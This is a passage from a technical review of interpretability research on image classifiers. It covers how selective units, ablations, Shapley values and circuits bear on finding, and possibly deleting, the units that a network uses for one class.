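It is puzzling that ordinary training produces so many selective units if networks don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why by tracking ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. The network has four main groups of layers, which they call modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules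 but stayed high in the last.

They also ablated units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, this did more damage in early epochs than later, most clearly in the third module, but removing units in random order always did more damage. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

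Next, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, at a strength of α = −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate. Those that got it only after five epochs did almost as well as ordinary networks, and in further tests, waiting one epoch was enough.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from the beginning of training. They found that early and late layers had unusually similar activations in the first epochs. From this they speculate that selective units first arise as crude shortcuts, which later layers can use directly before the network has learned anything better. They did not establish why the shortcuts help.

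Ranadive and colleagues' results give someone editing a model reason to look for class-specific units in the last layers. When they removed many units together, the selective units in the last module mattered more than random ones. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and found no link between selectivity and damage in late layers. The later results suggest that redundancy among units may have affected that finding.

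### Selective units with large activations

The selectivity index gives units A and C in the table above the same score, although C's activations are a hundredth as large. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues tested whether activation size matters in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022). For a given class and layer, they computed how much more strongly each unit responded to the class than to other classes, using a difference instead of a ratio. They split the units into four equal groups by this difference, then split each group into four equal groups by average activation, which gave 16 groups in total.

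They ablated each group in turn and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. A drop from first to fourth place, for example, is a rank deficit of three. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and for eight classes in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

In all four networks, ablating the group with both the highest selectivity and the highest activation did the most damage. Ablating neighbouring groups did far less, particularly in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, more of the groups mattered. The size of the damage and the layer where it was greatest also depended on the class. Ablating the most damaging group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. "Junco", a small bird, never fell by as many as 60, and its largest drop came from ablation in the last hidden layer.

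Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each group. This is a simple classifier that predicts the class from the group's activations alone, which shows whether those activations contain information about the class. Probes did well on units that responded much more to the target class than to others. They also did well on units that responded much less to it, because a unit's inactivity is evidence for a class if the unit is active for everything else. Yet removing these less responsive units had no effect on the network's recognition of the class.

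The likely explanation is that if a unit is already close to zero on pictures of juncos, setting it to zero changes almost nothing on those pictures. Ablating a selective unit with small activations also has little effect, because it removes only a small signal. Other reasons for a mismatch, such as redundancy, would still apply to units with large activations.

The method finds influential units better than selectivity alone does, but it does not yet identify class-specific ones. Hayne and colleagues scored each ablation by its effect on the target class, so their results don't show how much the same ablation damaged other classes.

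### The size of the weights

An editor could also ignore activations and look for units with large weights, a common way to decide what to keep when pruning a network. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this at the level of whole units. They summed the absolute values of each unit's weights and found that removing units with larger sums tended to cause larger drops in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. The sum isn't specific to any class, so it can help identify influential units but not the classes they influence.

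Chen and colleagues studied individual weights, so their results don't directly apply to units. They compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% that did most damage when removed one at a time, and found that the two sets overlapped by at most about 25%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size predicted the damage better than chance, but still poorly.

The overlap probably understates how much large weights matter. Chen and colleagues note that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and a noisy ranking moves the overlap towards the chance level. When they changed many weights together, changing the large ones had a much greater effect. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%.

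Chen and colleagues also set groups of weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. After losing the largest 10% of weights, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. When they divided these weights into smaller groups, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the others. They ran no significance tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the contrast between single weights and groups resembles Amjad and colleagues' finding that units have very small effects individually but large effects together.

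### What a unit contributes to the decision

A more direct approach is to combine a unit's activation with its effect on the output. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.2 for "truck", while another has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8. The first is five times as active, but it lowers the truck logit by 1, while the second raises it by 0.8. The calculation is harder in earlier layers because a unit's output passes through several nonlinear steps.

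Melander and colleagues estimate the unit's contribution by going from a baseline input to the real image in ten steps. At each step they multiply the change in the unit's activation by the sensitivity of the highest logit to that activation, then add up the results.

In ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many channels that are active on an image contribute little to the decision. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the same image. This link weakened with depth, which is another reason to expect cleaner edits in later layers. Contributions are estimates, and ablation is the test of whether they are right. As described earlier, the channel patterns derived from contributions did better on this test than those derived from activations.

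Their results for the vision transformer ViT-B show how far response and importance can differ. They first examined the 768 numbers that each vector carries in the residual stream. Every block adds to these numbers, so they are not units in the sense used here. In later layers, activation patterns in these numbers correlated more closely with particular classes. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the numbers most prominent in a class's activation pattern hurt a randomly chosen other class more than the target. Ablating the numbers with the largest contributions hurt the target more, and the advantage of choosing numbers by contribution was greatest in the late layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active features in these layers work against the class they represent, much as inhibitory neurons do in the brain.

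The test used only six trials per layer, each with ten target classes and ten images per class, so the results are better evidence of a general pattern than of the size of the effect in any one layer.

The hidden units of the MLP blocks showed weaker effects, partly because removing an entire MLP block lowered performance by only about 10%. Contribution was again a better guide than activation in the later layers, except the last ones. There, ablating units chosen by either measure affected the target class no more than other classes, although the units' activity still correlated closely with the classes. Melander and colleagues suggest that by this depth the information that drives the decision may already be in the residual stream. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) also found high activation to be a poor guide, since weakening the MLP units in the last four blocks of a ViT-B/16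 that were most active on a class left recognition of that class almost intact.

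## Small sets of units that are necessary or sufficient for a class

Deleting or repairing a class usually requires changing several units together. To test whether a set of units represents a class, an experimenter can remove either the set or every other unit in the layer, then check whether the network still recognises the class.

### Three properties of a set

A set of units is *necessary* for a class if the network can no longer recognise the class once the set is removed. It is *sufficient* if the network still recognises the class when all other units in the layer are removed. It is *specific* if removing it lowers accuracy on that class but hardly lowers it on any other.

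Removing a set of units is the same as keeping only the rest of the layer, so a set is necessary when the rest of the layer is not sufficient. The whole layer is always both necessary and sufficient, so finding that a set has either property is interesting only if the set is small. Chang and Bergen (2025) explain in *Bigram Subnetworks*, a study of language models, that a set can be necessary without being sufficient if it performs one indispensable step, and sufficient without being necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere.

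A made-up layer of five units shows how all three properties can come apart. Each unit outputs 1 if its object is in the picture and 0 if not, and the network computes four logits:

- ski resort = mountain + house
- mountain = 1.5 × mountain
- village = 1.5 × house
- bedroom = bed A + bed B + wardrobe

Ski resort pictures show a mountain and houses, mountain pictures show only a mountain, and village pictures show only houses. Nine in ten bedroom pictures show a bed, which activates both bed units, and the rest show only a wardrobe. The full network classifies every picture correctly. If all four logits are zero for a picture, it counts as an error.

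| Set | Class | Accuracy without the set | Accuracy with only the set | Other classes damaged by removal | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | Ski resort | 0% | 0% | Mountain | Necessary only |
| Bed A | Bedroom | 100% | 90% | None | Sufficient only |
| Wardrobe | Bedroom | 90% | 10% | None | Specific only |
| Mountain, house | Ski resort | 0% | 100% | Mountain, village | Necessary and sufficient |
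| Bed A, bed B, wardrobe | Bedroom | 0% | 100% | None | All three |

Deleting a class without harming others requires removing units that only that class needs. The classifier can't recognize "ski resort" without the mountain and house units, and can recognize it with those units alone, but removing them would also stop it from recognizing two other classes.

Real networks also contain sets of neurons that are sufficient but not necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a simple classifier that detects AI-written text from the activations of BERT, a language model. Sets of 53 to 92 neurons were enough for the task. For five of the six text generators tested, replacing those neurons' activations with their averages barely hurt the classifier's performance, because it could use thousands of other neurons with the same information.

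### Ski resorts in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, using the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. (The greedy search by Zhou and colleagues had tested only removal.) For each class, they set one unit at a time to zero and ranked the units by how much accuracy on the class fell. Then, without retraining, they either removed sets of top-ranked units or kept only those sets and removed the rest of the layer. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of these changes on validation images, 100 per class, so selection bias does not inflate the results.

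For "ski resort", the four highest-ranked units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

By these tests, 20 units, or 4% of the layer, are both necessary and sufficient for "ski resort". Removing some of the lowest-ranked units improved accuracy on that class, presumably because they supplied evidence for competing classes. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, and keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

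Bau and colleagues also found support for the ranking without removing any units. They used adversarial attacks, which alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but make the classifier give a label the attacker chose. When they attacked a picture of a ski resort so that the network labelled it "bedroom", the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones ranked as important to the original or target class.

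The ski resort experiment didn't search for the smallest possible set, so some of its 20 units may be superfluous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A sufficient set is locally minimal if dropping any one element makes it fail, subset-minimal if dropping any group of elements makes it fail, and cardinally minimal if no smaller sufficient set exists. The experiment doesn't establish any of these for the 20 units.

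The set is also sufficient only within its own layer. The 20 units receive their input from 12 intact convolutional layers, which may already extract most of the information needed to recognise ski resorts. Zhang restricted every layer of the vision transformer DeiT-III at once, looking for small sets of components sufficient to determine whether an image belonged to a given class. The 74,160 components included parts of the attention blocks as well as MLP units, and Zhang replaced those outside each set with their average activations. Over 100 ImageNet classes, the sets contained 15.0% of the components on average, or about 11,000. These sets are much larger than the set of 20 units, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because the architectures and procedures differ.

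A set that fails the keep-only test may still contain most of what matters. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the features selected in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, were not sufficient alone. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features recovered about half of the original output, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. When a random set of the same size replaced the selected one, restoring 4% recovered less than 25%.

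### What the two-way test measures

The figures of 53.5% for "ski resort" and 52.6% for all classes come from different tests and can't be compared directly. The overall figure measures how often the network picks the right label out of 365, and 52.6% is close to its normal performance. The ski resort figure comes from a two-way test in which the network separates ski resorts from everything else, with the two groups counted equally. Its score of 53.5% is barely above the 50% it would get by rejecting every picture.

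Write *h* for the share of ski resort pictures that the network accepts as ski resorts, and *f* for the share of other pictures that it wrongly accepts. Then:

balanced accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2, so *h* − *f* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The full network labels pictures of ski resorts as ski resorts at a rate 62.8 percentage points higher than it does other pictures. Removing the top four units shrinks this gap to 28.0 points. Removing the top 20 shrinks it to 7.0 points, a reduction of about 89%, and keeping only those 20 leaves a gap of 55.4 points, about 88% of the original.

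These results are strong, but the two-way test barely measures how well the network distinguishes similar classes. Places365 also includes "ski slope", "snowfield", "snowy mountain" and "chalet". If the non-ski-resort pictures come equally from the other 364 classes, these four supply only 1.1% of them. Mistaking all of those pictures for ski resorts, instead of rejecting them all, would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.55 points. The 20 units could therefore score 77.7% even if they were useless for telling a ski resort from a ski slope. This also helps explain how the same stripped-down network can do well on ski resorts but score only 2.1% over all classes.

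A test that uses only pictures of the target class is weaker still, because a network that labelled every picture as that class would score 100% on it, but only 50% on the balanced test. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to select channels that stay selected when a few of the example images change. In ResNet-101, keeping 33.6% of the channels for a class gave 95% accuracy on that class's ImageNet pictures, compared with 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of larger sets to competing or spurious features.

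### Damage to other classes

Bau and colleagues describe accuracy over all classes as "hardly affected" by the loss of the 20 ski resort units. The average fall of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it adds up to about 256 points across the 365 classes. The "ski resort" class could account for at most 100 of these, if its accuracy fell from 100% to zero, so the other classes must have lost at least 156 points in total.

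Rounding doesn't change this conclusion. The true fall could be from 0.6 to 0.8 points, or 219 to 292 class-points, which still leaves a net loss of at least 119 for the other classes. Each class has 100 validation images, so one class-point is one image. The ablation therefore increased the number of mislabeled images of other scenes by at least 119.

The real figure is probably higher, because the network didn't classify every ski resort correctly to begin with. If a picture is labelled "ski resort" when that class has the highest logit, and other pictures rarely get that label, then accuracy on "ski resort" fell from about 63% to about 7%, a loss of 56 class-points. The other classes would have lost about 200, more than three-quarters of the total.

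The loss of 119 pictures is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ablation had changed 2% of the other pictures in each direction at random, as assumed earlier, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 38 pictures, roughly a third of the loss. A comparison with 20 random units would be more informative, because removing any 20 units might reduce accuracy somewhat.

How the damage is distributed across classes matters a great deal for model editing. A total loss of 156 points, summed over classes, would be hard for most users to notice if it were spread evenly over 364 classes, at 0.4 points each, but it would be 39 points each if it were concentrated in "ski slope", "snowfield", "snowy mountain" and "chalet".

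The keep-only result also suggests that other classes depend on these 20 units. Accuracy over the 365 classes was 2.1%, and even perfect recognition of "ski resort" would contribute only about 0.3 percentage points of that. The rest must come from correct answers on other scenes, equivalent to recognising at least six or seven other classes perfectly.

### Shared units

With 20 units for each of 365 classes, the sets have 7,300 members in total. The layer has only 512 units, so each unit belongs to about 14 sets on average. If no two classes shared a unit, 512 units would be enough for only 25 classes.

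This much sharing follows from choosing 20 units per class, and it doesn't show which classes share units. Two sets of 20 units picked at random from 512 would have only 0.8 units in common on average, but "ski resort" could share ten units with "ski slope" and none with most other classes. If so, removing the "ski resort" units would greatly reduce accuracy on a few similar classes and leave the rest unaffected.

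*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) picked the 50 most useful of the 256 filters in an early network's last convolutional layer for each of 20 object classes. Two random sets of 50 would overlap by 19.5% on average. Most pairs of classes had little overlap, but related classes were more likely to share filters.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that classes differ in how many filters they need. In the network before fine-tuning, 15 filters gave 90% of full performance on "person", while "cow" and "sofa" needed 100. They trained a new linear classifier on each subset of filters, so these numbers don't show whether the original network would still recognise the class with only those filters.

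Zhang's class sets for DeiT-III also had a common core. About 2.66% of all components appeared in at least 90% of the sets, roughly 14 times as many as in random sets of the same sizes. This core made up about 18% of the average class's set, so removing a class's whole set would also remove components shared by nearly every other class.

#### The units that are easiest to name

Bau and colleagues tested how well each unit matches a concept people recognise, such as "tree". They compared the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 1% with the regions that a separate program had labelled as the concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two sets of regions cover. They labelled each unit with the highest-scoring of 1,825 concepts.

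They then counted how many classes had each unit among their top four. Units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if the network recognises scenes by their contents. A unit that detects snow or trees is useful for many scenes, and people have words for these things.

Unit 150 responds to airplanes, although Places365 has no airplane label. The dataset does have five aviation scenes: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. The unit's active regions match airplane outlines only loosely, with an overlap score of 9.0%, but a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

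The units that are easiest to name are often poor choices to remove when deleting one class. Someone looking through the set of units for the ski resort class might pick the snow unit because its role is obvious, but it probably matters for every snowy scene. A unit that matters to only one class would be safer to remove, but harder to recognise from the images that activate it.

### Excluding the units that matter to everything

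Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, avoid some of the shared units by leaving them out of the search. They studied Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 17,216 filters, on ImageNet. Their score for each filter is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's result fairly among its members. In principle, the calculation starts with every filter ablated and restores them one at a time in random order. A filter's value is the average change in performance when it returns:

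φ_i = average over random orders of [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of filters restored before filter *i*, and *V* is the network's performance with only the filters in brackets active. Trying every order is impossible, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average from a sample of orders. They ablate a filter by fixing its output at its mean.

The made-up bedroom units show the advantage of Shapley values over removing one unit at a time. Removing bed A or bed B alone causes no drop, while removing the wardrobe unit causes a 10-point drop, so a ranking by single removals would put the wardrobe first. The Shapley values are 45 points for each bed unit and 10 for the wardrobe, which better reflects how much evidence each supplies. The top-20 sets in VGG-16 came from single removals, so they could have missed units that back each other up. However, removing those sets did enough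 damage to show that any backups outside them were weak.

Ghorbani and Zou first ranked filters by their contribution to overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. The top 20 filters are necessary for most of the classes the network can recognise, very probably including "zebra", but they are not specific to zebras. A set of filters that is necessary for a class is therefore easy to find if it doesn't have to be specific to that class.

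To find filters for a single class, they excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest by their effect on the class. For each of the four classes they report ("carousel", "zebra", "police van" and "dumbbell"), removing 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. For "carousel", removing 10 filters lowered accuracy on the class to 20%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%.

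This is encouraging for model editing because it shows that a class can depend on a small set of filters outside those that matter most to the whole network. But part of the result follows from the exclusion itself, since the search could not choose the filters most likely to damage overall accuracy. It could still choose filters shared by only a few classes. For example, one of the most important filters for "dumbbell" responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. The same filter may well matter to "barbell", another ImageNet class.

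## Whether a class has a set of units of its own

An engineer who wants to edit one class needs to know how definite its set of units is. A list of the units for "dumbbell" could include some that the network also needs to recognize "barbell", and it could miss units that duplicate the function of those listed. The list could also change with different images, a different method or another copy of the network.

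### Backup units

Meyes and colleagues removed single units and pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their digit network. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the handwritten sixes after losing either unit alone, but misclassified those same sixes after losing both.

A ranking based on single removals does not count these sixes towards either unit's importance. Someone using it to delete the class could remove only one unit of the pair, and the network would still recognise these sixes.

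A unit can also back up another for only part of a class. The sixes that depended on the pair were spread fairly evenly over the different ways of writing the digit. But when Meyes and colleagues removed another pair, the ones and threes that were affected only when both units were gone formed tight clusters of similar-looking digits. Those two units probably backed each other up only for certain styles of handwriting. Removing both also raised accuracy on the digit five by 5.16 points, although the gains from removing each alone add up to only 3.59 points.

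Testing every pair becomes impractical as layers grow. The 20 units in this layer make 190 pairs, but the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer make 130,816, and the 36,864 MLP units in ViT-Base make about 680 million. Testing pairs would also miss cases where three units can substitute for one another. Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values partly avoid the problem.

A backup may be in a different layer. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights, which should include many backups within a layer. In one layer, raising the share of filters removed from 10% to 25% made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that other filters in the layer, or other layers, held the same features.

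In the later *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues looked for populations of units that work together. They trained a small convolutional network separately on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and FashionMNIST. For each network, they drew a map that placed units close together if they responded similarly to the test images. They coloured the map in three ways: by each unit's activation on one example image, by its class selectivity, and by how selectively its removal affected one class's accuracy.

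For the same class, the three colourings highlighted different parts of the map, and some parts were highlighted for several classes. The number of units also varied by class. In the FashionMNIST network, more than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers. A fixed quota, such as 20 units per class, will therefore be too large for some classes and too small for others. The mismatch between the colourings is less certain, because the researchers compared the maps by eye and a single image may not represent its class well.

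They also removed a random half of the units in each layer and repeated this 100 times. In the digit network, this hurt recognition of sevens most and threes least. Sevens may use more of the network, or threes may have more backup units. Random removal can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Units that respond to several things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If later layers use it for both, removing it to delete a cat class would also reduce the model's accuracy on car classes.

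A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. For example, a layer of four units can represent six features, because four units make six different pairs. Each feature sets both units in its pair to 1. The next layer detects a feature by adding up its two units, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero.

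When one feature is present, its detector outputs 1 and the other five output 0, but when two are present, at least one detector for an absent feature also responds. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. In a layer with hundreds of units, the combinations can be much more distinct than here, which reduces interference.

To delete one of the six features by ablation, an editor has to switch off one or both of its units. Switching off one also disables two other features, and switching off both disables four of the other five. Changing the feature's detector would leave the other features intact, but the layer would still represent the deleted feature.

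Polysemantic units can arise without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, a network has no more features than units, but the features don't line up with individual units. For example, one feature might raise the output of two units, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both units respond to both features, yet an editor could remove either feature cleanly by changing the right combination of the two units. This misalignment can't fully explain polysemantic units in real classifiers. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a unit hurt the worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction did, so units must line up with something that matters to classes.

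#### Broad concepts instead of unrelated ones

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence, presented it as a working hypothesis.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata also revisits the example that introduced superposition in this network, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He reports that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons, although researchers had assumed that later neurons did.

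The essay's main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

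The two accounts predict different effects on other classes when someone edits a classifier. Under superposition, removing the units for "convertible" could damage any class that shares them, even one unlike a car. On Cammarata's account, the damage should fall mainly on classes that resemble the target, such as "sports car" and "minivan", and should affect fewer classes as the network grows. Neither account guarantees that a class has units of its own, because a neuron for cars in general is easy to describe but is still used for every car class.

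Earlier ablation results fit the second account better. Removing the waterfall, bed and trade-sign units did the most damage to classes with something visible in common. But these results cover only the worst-hit classes, for units chosen as examples, so superposition could still cause many smaller losses in unrelated classes. A researcher could check this by ablating the units for the same class in networks of different widths and comparing the accuracy drops across all the other classes.

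*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, but quotes no experiments against it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Most of the follow-up work concerns language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons in these models can be described concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. The most relevant result for editing is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but making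 a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so small edits aren't necessarily possible even when neurons are clearly interpretable.

### Different images of the same class

If a class has a definite set of components, a researcher should find nearly the same set whichever images of the class they use. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, tested this in vision transformers by looking for circuits, which are sets of connections that together produce a behaviour. The connections run between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so these circuits are much coarser than sets of units.

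Each connection carries one component's output, through the residual stream, into the input of a later component. To find the circuit for a class, Żukowska and colleagues paired each image with a copy in which they had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They then tested the connections one after another, replacing what each carried for the original image with what it carried for the copy. If this hardly changed the logit for the class, they dropped the connection for good and moved on to the next. The input to any component was then:

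input = sum over kept connections (original image) + sum over dropped connections (copy without the object)

In a ViT-Base classifier, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections maintained nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. This is a lenient test because it measures sufficiency only on images of that class.

To measure stability, Żukowska and colleagues found 20 circuits for each class, each from a different sample of 128 images. They compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class generally scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If two circuits are the same size, this means 75% to 89% of the connections in one also appear in the other. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of all connections would score about 0.05.

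The agreement is far better than chance, but up to a quarter of a circuit can change with the sample. Only 34.5% of the connections (apparently counting only those found at least once) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections leaving attention heads were the least stable. Overlap rose steadily as the samples grew from 8 images to 128, so some of the variation is sampling noise that more images would reduce.

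Żukowska and colleagues attribute much of the rest to redundancy, which could cause it through the way their procedure drops connections. If either of two connections is enough, the procedure can drop whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. A slight difference between samples can change which one it keeps, and each choice affects later ones. The resulting circuit is sufficient for the class but leaves out a working backup, so removing the circuit might not delete the class.

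#### Circuits for similar classes

The stable part of a circuit isn't exclusive to its class either. When Żukowska and colleagues compared the connections that appeared in all 20 runs for each class, dog breeds shared many more of them with each other than with unrelated classes. Among complete circuits, the one for "revolver" was most similar to those for "rifle" and "assault rifle". Wang and colleagues also found that similar classes have similar influential neurons. In the small FashionMNIST network, however, the populations of units for similar classes did not necessarily have similar patterns.

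Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits for two classes, keeping only the connections that were in at least one of them. Without further training, the merged circuit could tell the two classes apart. They then searched directly for circuits that distinguished the same pairs of classes, and found that most of the connections in these belonged to the circuits of both classes.

Merging shows that one class's circuit can work alongside another's. Deleting a class requires removing one circuit while the other keeps working, and the many connections they share make this harder. An editor could remove only the connections unique to the target class, but that might not stop the network from recognising it.

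### Different methods

Researchers also disagree on how to choose the units. Wang and colleagues choose one MLP neuron per layer for each image, which gives a path through the network. They work from the first layer to the last, adding the neuron in each layer that most increases a joint score. To compute the score, they raise the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and measure at each step how sensitive the probability of the correct class is to those neurons.

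The score multiplies each neuron's value by the summed sensitivities of all the chosen neurons, so it isn't a literal share of the probability. In one model its average is 1.0086, although no probability can change by more than 1. Ablation is therefore the better evidence. Removing each image's path lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in ViT-B/16, while removing the most active neuron in each layer left it almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues choose the neurons for each image using its correct label, so the result shows that these neurons affect the decision, but not that the whole class relies on one fixed set.

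They came closer to testing fixed sets in another experiment. For each class, they used 40 images to choose five neurons per layer, removed the rest of the MLP neurons and tested the network on ten more images of the class. It kept 54.1% accuracy with its attention blocks intact and only 60 of its 36,864 MLP neurons. Choosing the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%. The two rules were almost equally good at choosing which neurons to keep, even though they differed clearly when Wang and colleagues removed the chosen neurons, so a set that passes this test may be one of many that would.

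Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, work backwards from the logit for a class. They find the 50 image patches that raise the logit most, estimate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to it on those patches, and keep the top 16 neurons. They then repeat the procedure for each of these neurons, layer by layer. In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, removing the chosen neurons did much more damage than removing random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), removing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had a minimal effect.

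The method is stable under small changes to its own settings. Using anywhere from 30 to 190 patches instead of 50 left at least 14 of the 16 neurons the same on average. Switching to another method changed much more. For ten classes, Cao and colleagues compared their sets with equally large ones from two earlier methods, NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT:

| Methods compared | Neurons in common, ResNet-50 | Neurons in common, GoogLeNet |
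|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 72% | 79% |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 49% | 56% |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 48% | 55% |

So between a fifth and a half of the neurons that one method assigns to a class are missing from another method's set. In examples involving bald eagles and great white sharks, removing the groups of neurons chosen by NeuCEPT had no effect on the predicted probabilities, while removing NeurFlow's groups changed them substantially. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because one method finds less influential neurons, not only because the network has several equally good sets.

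#### Neurons or learned features

A different unit of analysis may give smaller or more complete sets. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares circuits made of neurons, here the individual numbers in the residual stream, with circuits made of features that a sparse autoencoder learned from those numbers. It builds both kinds of circuit the same way, selecting the components in the last layer that most affect the target logit, then the components in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on back to the start.

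The main test keeps only the selected components and measures how much of the target logit remains. A score of 0% matches the result with no components, and 100% matches the result with the full model. The scores are averages over circuits of different sizes, measured on 1,500 ImageNet images. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels.

| Components kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
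|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In CLIP, the selected neurons did only slightly better than random ones at preserving the logit, while the selected features preserved most of it. Someone editing such a model would probably do better to change learned combinations than single numbers in the residual stream, the running sum that every block adds to. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's argument, which concerns neurons inside layers.

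The search method also made a large difference. Correcting for noisy gradients raised the score for neurons in the supervised ViT from 26.3% to 61.4%, so a low score for neurons can partly reflect a poor search. Removing neurons was a much less informative test, because removing random ones destroyed 81% to 88% of the logit, by the same kind of average, while removing the selected ones destroyed 94% to 95%.

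### Different training runs

A unit's position in a layer is meaningful only within its own network. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's behavior, and nothing makes two training runs with different random starting weights put similar units in the same position. Unit 150 responds to airplanes in one VGG-16, but unit 150 in a retrained copy could respond to anything. To compare networks, researchers have to match units by what they do.

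Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which class removing a unit hurts most, and it did far better than chance on copies of AlexNet it had not been trained on. The relation between a unit's response and the damage from removing it is therefore partly general, although this doesn't show that every class has a matching set of units in each copy.

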